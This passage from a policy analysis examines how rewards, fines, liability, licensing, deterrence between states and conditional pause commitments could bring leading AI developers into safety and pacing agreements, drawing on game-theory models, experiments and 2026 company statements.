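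This benefit is hard to offer the leader in a chain where it joins last, because the followers would already have written the rules. They could keep a seat open for the leader until a fixed date, or allocate seats by a formula based on capability. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, guarantees board seats to the ten countries that its outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology.

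A leading developer may not have to accept much restraint to influence the rules. In September 2026, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, and that the government was considering making the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. If the accord becomes law, its signatories will have influenced the starting text while accepting little restraint. That makes influence less useful as a reward for joining a stricter agreement.

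A legal safe harbour protects a developer from some penalties if it follows agreed rules. Only lawmakers, or regulators with the necessary powers, can provide one. The European Commission offered a mild version in 2025, when it let developers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they were complying with the EU's AI Act. It also said that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. A leader with many users has more to lose in court than a small rival, so it should value this protection more. The protection would have to be narrow, though, because a developer that is safe from claims over serious harm has less reason to prevent such harm.

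Governments could also favour members when they buy AI. This might matter a lot to a follower that needs a large, reliable customer. A leader has other buyers, and a defence ministry will be reluctant to refuse the most capable system just because its developer hasn't signed.

Faster approvals look more attractive to a leader, because a lead over other companies may last only a few months. American drug regulation gives an idea of what faster review can be worth. A company that develops a treatment for certain neglected diseases can earn a voucher that cuts the target time for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015. An AI regulator should speed up approvals by cutting waiting time, and keep its tests at full length. The benefit exists only where developers need approval, whether to release models or to build data centres.

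Governments and chipmakers could provide compute to developers that join early. This would appeal mainly to followers, since the leader probably has plenty. The extra compute would work against a pacing agreement unless the providers restricted it to safety research.

Withholding shared safety research from non-members is a poor way to encourage them to join. The leader may already know more than the other developers and have little to gain from the research. If an outsider does lack a way to keep its models under control, withholding that method endangers everyone. Members could instead offer early access to joint testing facilities or a role in choosing research projects, while still publishing findings that prevent serious accidents.

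#### Standing with recruits and customers

Some benefits of joining early arise without anyone organising them. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract talented people and other companies copy those practices to compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

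This kind of good reputation mainly benefits early adopters, because the first company to let in outside evaluators stands out more than the fifth. As more companies join, staying out becomes embarrassing, so the remaining companies can still face pressure to join after the advantage of being early has gone.

Amodei is describing Anthropic's own recruitment and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how strong the effect is. It is probably strongest for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy without losing much. A company that holds back its best model may attract some researchers but lose others who want to work at the frontier. Customers may approve of its caution but still buy a better product elsewhere.

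A developer's example influences others most when that developer is ahead, so a leader could cite its good influence as a reason to keep racing. An agreement would weaken this reason if it let the leader gain the same influence by accepting a verified limit.

### The risk of entrenching the leaders

The main objection to early-adopter benefits is that they can protect the companies already ahead. A large developer has lawyers, security staff and testing teams ready, so it can often sign first. If it then receives government contracts, quicker approvals and influence over the rules, smaller rivals will find it even harder to catch up. Trager and colleagues describe industry capture of standards bodies as a constant concern. The ozone treaty was effective, but according to Maxwell and Briscoe, large chemical producers gained from it while small ones, especially in developing countries, couldn't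 compete in the new markets.

Starting the chain with a follower reduces the problem, because the first bonus goes to a challenger. An expiry date on the bonus also helps, because the first follower needs slightly more than 4 only for the year in which it is the sole member. If it received 5 every year, it would eventually get 35 a year while an otherwise identical follower got 30, for reasons unrelated to safety.

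The bonus for joining early can expire while membership stays open. A new developer should get the same market access as the founders as soon as it accepts the same duties, and an independent body should decide whether it qualifies. Otherwise the founders could keep competitors waiting. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, forbids its members to repeat tests that others have already done, partly to stop them from making approval needlessly difficult. An AI agreement could use the same rule.

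Open entry does little for a company that can't afford the duties. Many proposals therefore regulate only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but the suggested thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues found range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A threshold at the low end could impose frontier-level costs on developers far from the frontier, while one at the high end would exempt most of them but might miss a dangerous model trained efficiently. Members would have to revise the threshold as methods improved, and the founders shouldn't control that decision alone. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, for example, divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic groups so that industry can't dominate.

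These safeguards also make early membership less valuable to a leader. In the example, the leader needs more than 8 a year for as long as it could do better outside, so a bonus that expires after a year won't keep it in the agreement. Market access can last without favouring the founders if any developer can earn it on the same terms. Governments can also tax exceptional profits from the agreement, as Congress did with CFCs. They should announce the tax before anyone joins, because a leader that expects them to take back its reward later will value the offer less.

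## Fines, liability and threats against those who refuse or cheat

A developer that joins an agreement may still cheat in secret, and the usual remedy is to punish members who get caught. But inspectors make mistakes, so even honest members risk punishment, which a developer can avoid by not joining. A penalty large enough to stop cheating can therefore give a leading developer another reason to stay out.

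### How large a fine can be

In August 2026 a writer with no formal training in game theory posted a short model of this problem on an online forum. Its value lies in the algebra, which any reader can check. A developer can join and obey, join and cheat in secret, or stay out. Its choice depends on seven quantities:

- V is the value of membership.
- C is the cost of following the rules.
- G is the extra gain from secretly breaking them.
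- H is the cost of hiding the violation.
- F is the loss from a sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence.
- pcheat is the chance that a cheat suffers the sanction.
- phonest is the chance that an honest member suffers it by mistake.

The payoffs are:

- Join and obey: V − C − phonest × F
- Join and cheat: V + G − H − pcheat × F
- Stay out: 0

A cheat gains G and also saves C. If inspectors are more likely to punish a cheat than an honest member, obeying beats cheating when

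F > (G + C − H) / (pcheat − phonest).

Joining and obeying beats staying out when

F < (V − C) / phonest.

The first line is the compliance condition and the second is the participation condition. The fine has to satisfy both.

In the post's example, the value of membership, V, rises in proportion to coverage and reaches 0.80 at full coverage, so it is 0.48 at 60 percent coverage. C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10. Inspectors punish half of all cheats and 6 percent of honest members. At 60 percent coverage, the fine must be more than 0.45/0.44, or about 1.023, to make obeying better than cheating, and less than 0.28/0.06, or about 4.667, to make obeying better than staying out. A fine of 1.46 makes obeying better than either alternative by about 0.192. With that fine, honest developers do better outside unless coverage exceeds about 36 percent.

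Raising the fine by half, to 2.19, increases the margin over cheating to 0.514 but cuts the margin over staying out to 0.149. Raising the detection probability, pcheat, by half, to 75 percent, increases the margin over cheating to 0.557 and leaves the margin over staying out at 0.192. Better detection doesn't leave honest members worse off, as long as inspectors don't also accuse more of them.

The post assumes that every developer gets zero by staying out, which leaves out the leader's main reason to refuse. If a leader expects to get 0.22 by staying out, the upper limit on the fine becomes (V − C − 0.22)/phonest.

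| Case | Fine must exceed | Upper limit, outside option 0 | Upper limit, outside option 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.02 | 4.67 | 1.00 |
| Inspectors punish 75% of cheats | 0.65 | 4.67 | 1.00 |
| Inspectors punish 3% of honest members | 0.96 | 9.33 | 2.00 |
| Inspectors punish 75% of cheats and 15% of honest members | 0.75 | 1.87 | 0.40 |

In the original example, any fine large enough to stop this leader from cheating also keeps it out of the agreement. Better detection or fewer false accusations would solve the problem, but inspectors who catch more cheats by accusing more readily would make it worse. If the leader's outside option is above 0.28, it refuses to join even with no fine.

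A member could also leave the agreement instead of paying a fine. The organiser could prevent this by holding a deposit from each member, but a leading developer would count the deposit as part of the cost of joining.

### Penalties that reach outsiders

Like exclusion from markets, some penalties make staying out less attractive. In the starting example, the race is worth 64 to the leader and an equal split is worth 47.5. A penalty that cuts the value of racing by more than 16.5 points, or about 26 percent, would make the leader accept the split. This works only if someone has enough power over the leader to impose the penalty and the leader believes that they will.

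#### Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for the damage its systems cause, whether or not it has joined the agreement. It gives developers a reason to join if the agreement makes accidents rarer, because a member then expects to pay less than a developer that races.

Courts have power over a company with assets in their country, and they can use it without a new political decision each time. But they can't collect more than the company has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth 100 has a 1 percent chance of causing harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 100, but the company's expected payment is only 1. In the starting example, the leader already gets nothing after a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't change its decision.

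Liability therefore has to work mainly through smaller accidents. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes extra damages when such an accident shows that a developer was risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. But courts are slow, and a company's lead may last only months. Lawmakers can also protect an industry they want to grow from liability. In 1957 the US Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies for accidents, partly to encourage private investment.

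#### Licences

A licensing law forbids a developer to train or release certain systems without permission. It can remove most of the reward for refusing to cooperate, and it can act before an accident happens. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares AI with vaccines. A vaccine maker that cuts corners to finish first still needs approval before it can profit, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy its system without it.

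A licensing requirement can work without taking away everything an unlicensed leader could win. If the leader could keep 70 percent of its winnings without a licence, perhaps by selling abroad, the race would be worth 44.8 to it and it would accept the equal split. A rule that covers only public release may not reduce the winnings enough, because the developer could still use the model internally to speed up its research.

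A government can require companies on its territory to hold a licence, but it may not be willing to refuse one to the leading developer. If it fears a foreign rival, stopping its own best developer would hurt the country as well as the company. A leader that expects officials to give way will treat the licence as a formality. The threat of refusal is more credible if the law sets out the tests in advance and gives the decision to an agency that can't waive them.

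#### Threats between states

No court or licensing agency has the power over a leading state that it has over a company. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states could restrain one another by threatening to disable any project that sought dominance through superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

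If a leading state thinks a rival has a 40 percent chance of stopping its project, the value of racing in the starting example falls from 64 to 38.4. It would then prefer the equal split, as long as joining ends the threat. If it still expects a 25 percent chance of sabotage after joining, the split is worth only 35.6 and it keeps racing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling for the general rule that deterrence requires both a credible threat against an adversary that defects and credible restraint towards one that cooperates.

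Critics doubt the threat can be credible enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state must act before its rival's project succeeds, so it must know how far the project has got. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while AI research has no equally obvious moment at which an ordinary project becomes a bid for dominance. A state that misjudges this moment may attack a project that posed no such threat, which has the same effect as a high p_honest (the chance that an honest developer is fined) in the model of fines.

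*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as promising, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. But it expects deterrence to slow AI progress only temporarily, and it warns of military escalation. If projects became hard to sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that threatening to stop it can be proportionate self-defence. Even if that is right, the leader may not see the threat as self-defence and may respond by hiding or defending its project.

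A leading state could instead arrange its own punishment in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure that would automatically degrade if there were credible evidence that the United States had broken its word. The punishment would not depend on a rival's courage or military strength. However, the United States could train new systems without the mechanism, so the arrangement would also have to detect such systems and treat them as a violation.

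### Rewards and punishments in evolutionary models

The computer scientist The Anh Han and several colleagues have used evolutionary game theory to compare rewards with punishments. In these models, players use different strategies and tend to copy those who do better. The results show which behaviour spreads under given incentives, without assuming that anyone works out the best choice in advance.

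#### Punishment can't reach a player that never joins

*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) treats joining an agreement and keeping it as separate decisions. Two players can agree to cooperate before they play a prisoner's dilemma, but joining the agreement reduces their payoffs. In the game, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. An institution can spend a fixed budget either on rewarding players who keep the agreement or on punishing those who break it.

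Suppose the budget for rewards or punishments is 2 per player. With rewards, two honest members each get 3 minus the cost of joining, so membership beats mutual defection if that cost is below 3. With punishments, they each get 1 minus the cost, so the cost must be below 1. Punishment lowers a cheating member's payoff but leaves an outsider's payoff at 0.

In Han's simulations, rewards produced more cooperation than punishments unless the budget and the cost of joining were both low. The advantage of rewards grew with the cost of joining, which is likely to be highest for a leading developer. Cooperation often rose further when the institution spent part of the budget on rewarding everyone who joined. Spending too much on this attracted players who joined and then defected, because too little money was left to encourage compliance.

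Han assumes that a unit of budget changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether it funds a reward or a punishment. In practice, an institution has to reward every member that complies, but it rarely has to collect a fine that deters violations. Rewards may therefore be better at persuading a leading developer to join, but too expensive to be the only way of keeping all members compliant.

#### When sanctions suppress useful innovation

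Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and advance s times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of losing everything. If the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, there are three ranges of risk:

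| Risk of losing everything, p | Range when s is 1.5 | Better for the two developers together | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle range needs intervention. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this also slows the safe developer. It can reward a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds the rival up.

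In the middle range, punishment was usually at least as effective as reward. It could reduce unsafe development even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. A reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If the giver loses speed a and the recipient gains speed b, developers that give rewards can displace unsafe ones once p exceeds 1 − (1 + b − a)/(3s), which is 44 percent when a is 1.5, b is 3 and s is 1.5. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because safe developers do better by accepting rewards and never giving any. But they can still replace unsafe developers before safe developers that give nothing replace them.

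When the risk was below 33 percent, punishment that did little harm to the punisher and a lot to the target backfired, because it made safe development spread even though the two developers would have gained more from moving fast. Rewards let fast development continue. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

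That advice applies only partly to catastrophic risk. In the model, an accident harms only the developer that took the risk, so "useful" innovation means innovation that benefits developers. If an accident could also kill bystanders, skipping precautions might harm society at a much lower p. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed would also work against an agreement to slow the frontier, so such an agreement would have to reward members in some other way.

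The later paper on voluntary commitments proposes avoiding over-regulation by punishing only developers that pledge to be safe and break the pledge, not those that openly refuse. In its model, developers that refused to pledge and moved fast became most common when risk was low. Across much of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy was to pledge, develop safely if the rival also pledged, and punish a rival that broke its promise. Refusing to pledge gave no easy advantage over developers using this strategy, because they also skipped precautions when their rival refused.

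In Han and colleagues' model, some developers pledged and then cheated when punishment was weak. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one remedy. The developers in the model start from the same position and differ only in strategy. A real leader expects to win a race, so it may be much less worried that a follower will respond to its refusal by racing.

### Experiments with people and language models

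In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han tested a similar race with people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player furthest along at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

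A winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment, if it had done so in every round. The last column of the table gives each player's expected payoff if both always chose unsafe development, compared with 59 if both always chose safe development.

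| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round one | Payoff if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 6.8 |

Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent treatments, which was the comparison they had planned. In the 10 percent treatment, which they added later, participants chose unsafe development somewhat more often. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in statistical models that also accounted for traits such as age, sex and nationality. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand in a separate task, didn't predict unsafe choices.

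The scoring rules may help explain why a higher maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. A regulator that scales fines to the size of a violation could face the same problem if a small violation is enough to win a large prize.

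The rival's behaviour mattered more than the level of risk. When neither player was unusually far ahead, a player who had just chosen safe development had about 80 percent higher odds of making an unsafe choice next if the rival had just made one. After both had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead went with about 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. This second result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the pattern reversed when the player had just made an unsafe choice. Domingos and Han had not planned these tests in advance, and they caution that the associations may not be causal.

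The experiment gives some reason to expect that leaders and followers will respond differently to penalties and that visible cheating will spread, but it is weak evidence about the size of any effect on real firms. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, and their risk-taking could harm only themselves. The setback depended on luck, whereas a company can avoid a fine by hiring lawyers, lobbying for weaker rules or moving abroad. The experiment didn't test fines, rewards or inspections, and Domingos and Han leave monitoring and liability to future work. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models of AI development mostly assume that the winner takes everything. Firms that can earn good profits in second place should need smaller penalties to deter them from racing.

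In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same race with language models as the players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They compared 60 sequences of choices from each of seven models with those of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some models responded much more sharply to risk than people did. Claude Opus 5, for example, almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

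These choices may not reflect an understanding of the incentives. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Telling a model to act as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Simulations with language models are a poor way to decide how large fines on real companies need to be, because the answer could depend mainly on the model and the wording of its prompt.

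## Promises that take effect only if rivals join

A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only if named others do the same. It can start without an authority to collect fines or someone to pay for bonuses. A developer that promises to slow down once its two closest rivals do never has to slow down alone.

### Why signing becomes safe

An assurance contract puts such promises into one document that binds nobody until enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding sites use the same rule when they charge backers only if pledges reach the target.

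The table uses the payoffs from the first prisoner's dilemma. A contract takes effect only if both developers sign it, and the example assumes they then comply.

| Arrangement | A's choice | A gets if B holds back or signs | A gets if B races or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Hold back | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| No contract | Race | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Assurance contract | Sign | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Assurance contract | Refuse | 1.0 | 1.0 |
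| Contract that pays signers 0.1 if it fails | Sign | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Contract that pays signers 0.1 if it fails | Refuse | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without a contract, A does better by racing, whatever B does. The assurance contract removes A's worst outcome, holding back alone for a payoff of 0.6. It also removes A's best outcome, racing alone for 3.2, because B is free to race if A refuses to sign. Under the contract, signing is never worse for A than refusing, and it is better if B signs.

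If A is sure that B will refuse, however, it gets 1.0 whether or not it signs, so it has no reason to sign, and both refusing is still an equilibrium. Suppose signing costs 0.05 in legal fees and management time. A will then sign only if it thinks B is more than about 3 percent likely to sign. That threshold is low, but developers could still fall short of it if each is convinced the others will refuse.

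The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). The organiser promises that if too few parties sign, it will pay those who did. With a payment of 0.1, A gets 1.1 by signing when B refuses, so signing is better whatever B does, which is what "dominant" means here. The same is true for B, so both sign and the organiser pays nothing. In Tabarrok's version, the organiser is a business that earns a fee when the contract succeeds. For AI, a government or a foundation could put up the money.

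In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested these payments in laboratory fundraising campaigns. The payments made campaigns much more likely to succeed, and paying only early contributors worked about as well as paying everyone. But people giving small sums to a shared project are in a very different position from companies competing for a market.

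The contract determines only who joins. Once both have signed, A could still get 3.2 by racing in secret, so the members also need inspections and penalties.

### When the leader's signature is essential

Treaties often include a minimum-membership clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until a set number of countries, or particular ones, have ratified it. The clause protects early members from carrying the burden alone and can also stop a leader from free-riding. In the earlier example with four followers, the leader stayed out because it got 18 a year outside and only 10 as a member.

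Now suppose the agreement takes effect only if it covers 70 percent of frontier capacity. The four followers have 15 percent each, or 60 percent together, so the agreement can't take effect without the leader, and the leader can't free-ride on it. The leader gets 10 if it joins and nothing if it doesn't, so it joins without a bonus.

But the clause also gives the leader great power over the terms. The leader and any two followers reach 70 percent, so the others can replace any single follower but not the leader. Each follower gains 30 a year if everyone joins, and nothing if the leader stays out, because the agreement then doesn't take effect. The four followers would therefore give up as much as 120 a year to keep the leader in. If they could go ahead without the leader, they would gain 14 each and would give up at most 64. The leader could take the difference as money, softer limits or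 extra votes.

The Kyoto Protocol gave Russia this kind of power. The treaty could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17 percent. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia. By the time Russia ratified it in 2004, Russia had won larger credits for its forests and the European Union's support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

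The leader may also doubt that the others would cancel the agreement if it refused to join. In the example, the followers gain 14 each by going ahead without the leader, so they would have good reason to lower the threshold. A leader that expects this will stay out and collect its 18. The clause works best when partial restraint is worth little to the followers, which may be true in AI if a leader outside the agreement would keep advancing the frontier.

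An agreement that requires too many members may never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so the treaty is still not in force.

### Conditions that a developer expects to fail

A conditional commitment helps a leader that would rather both developers slow down than both race, but fears slowing down alone. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's example is in this position, because it benefits from slowing down only if the follower later does the same. A binding promise from the follower would remove that risk.

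A conditional promise gives a leader that prefers the race no reason to sign. The leader in the earlier deadlock example values joint restraint at 2.5 and a joint race at 2.8, so if the follower signs, the leader loses 0.3 by signing too. Tabarrok's payment doesn't change this, because the organiser pays only when the follower refuses. To sign, this leader would need a side payment or new evidence about the danger.

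The leader could still announce a conditional promise that it expects never to have to keep. Suppose the announcement brings goodwill worth 0.05, and the leader loses 0.3 if its rivals meet the condition. The announcement is worthwhile as long as the leader thinks the chance of that happening is below about 17 percent. A developer that wants to race can therefore make the same promise as one that sincerely wants restraint.

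Four details make the sentence more informative, because they let outsiders see whether the time to act has come:

- **Named rivals.** A promise to slow down "if others do" lets a developer point to anyone who hasn't.
- **A measurable trigger**, such as the amount of computation in a training run or a score on an agreed test.
- **A verifier** other than the developer, with enough access to check.
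- **A deadline**, after which the developer must either act or announce that its rivals did not meet the condition.

For example, developer A could promise not to train any model with more than a stated amount of computation for six months from 1 July, if B and C accept the same limit by 1 June and let a named evaluator check compliance every month. Anyone could later tell whether A had kept its promise. A developer could still set a condition that no rival would accept, but its rivals could then say so and propose a different one.

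Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, has asked for something similar. After AI companies slowed some of their own work in 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that the frontier needed predictable, verifiable pacing and that one-off decisions to slow down were not enough.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its Charter, published in April 2018. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It expected to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

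This promise suits a follower, because it takes effect when a rival is winning and requires only that the rival be careful. It could still make the leader safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger, and a close competitor that steps aside enlarges the lead.

The wording is too loose to give a leader that confidence. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI never defined a value-aligned project or how close to AGI a project has to be. Felstead sees this lack of fixed criteria as a more basic problem than the risk of OpenAI changing its criteria later. The Charter names no rival, outside judge or date. OpenAI could decline to assist any competitor by deciding that the competitor was not careful enough.

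It is also doubtful whether the promise still stands. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that under these the company would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the newer document leaves the promise out, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's statement is closer to an assurance contract. On 4 June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI that can design its own successors. They call for systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed. If such systems existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

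Both conditions are hard to meet. The verification systems must exist first, and Favaro and Clark think they would be harder to build than those for missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A meaningful pause would then need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms. Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but they don't propose any. "We expect" is also a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. If other labs slowed down and Anthropic didn't, Anthropic could probably find a condition that the others had failed to meet.

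Anthropic has given some evidence that it wants the conditions to be met. It said it would research the missing verification systems and bring other companies and policymakers together to discuss coordination. A company that hoped to avoid a pause would have less reason to help remove the main obstacle to one.

Anthropic had earlier promised to pause whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, mainly on the grounds that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. The June statement is a more serious offer of coordination than the Charter, but it is a retreat from Anthropic's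 first policy because the company's restraint would now depend on its competitors.

Anthropic's offer to slow down still stands, but its offer to pause looks weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive asked companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to unchecked progress, and said that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that does not depend on what rivals do.

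### A pause triggered by a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out an earlier and more precise design. As Felstead summarises it, developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research. The other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes after researchers have studied the danger, added precautions and met agreed safety thresholds.

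The trigger is a test result, which is much easier to check than whether a rival is "value-aligned". It also means nobody has to pause over a purely theoretical danger, so a leader that doubts the risk could sign and expect to carry on as before.

The burden would still fall unevenly, because the leader will usually be the first to build a model that fails a test. Followers with less capable systems can keep working until those systems are similar enough to the failed model for the pause to cover them. The pause then acts like a capability ceiling that lets followers catch up. A leader would also have reason to avoid tests it might fail, which is why the choice of evaluator matters so much.

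Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The table gives Felstead's view of how each would fare under US antitrust law.

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to have a third party test their models, to share failures and to pause | High |
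| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | None |

### Why a pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, because rivals that jointly produce less can charge more and leave customers with less choice.

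A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, concludes that a formal pause agreement would run a serious risk of being per se illegal, and that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against one. The features that would make a pause effective, such as commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A developer that adds named rivals and a measurable trigger to its promise therefore makes the promise more credible but also increases its legal risk.

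Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, so a court can't uphold an agreement on the ground that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended a joint pause on safety grounds would be making a similar argument.

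Felstead sees some room for a different result. Courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and they might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that protects people who aren't customers of any AI company. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

The risk became concrete in September 2026, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of all paying users (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the first pacing essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded in agreement. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company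 slowing down by itself.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. A lawsuit doesn't establish that the companies broke the law, and public support for an idea falls short of a binding deal. But the case is an awkward precedent for conditional commitments, because when one company publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do, and they reply that they will, a plaintiff can present the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

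### Making coordination lawful

#### Agency guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would not challenge. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors stopped representing their joint position in 2024. Felstead reports that the agencies have since opened a public inquiry on the subject, and suggests that new guidelines should say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Companies can also describe a specific joint plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue.

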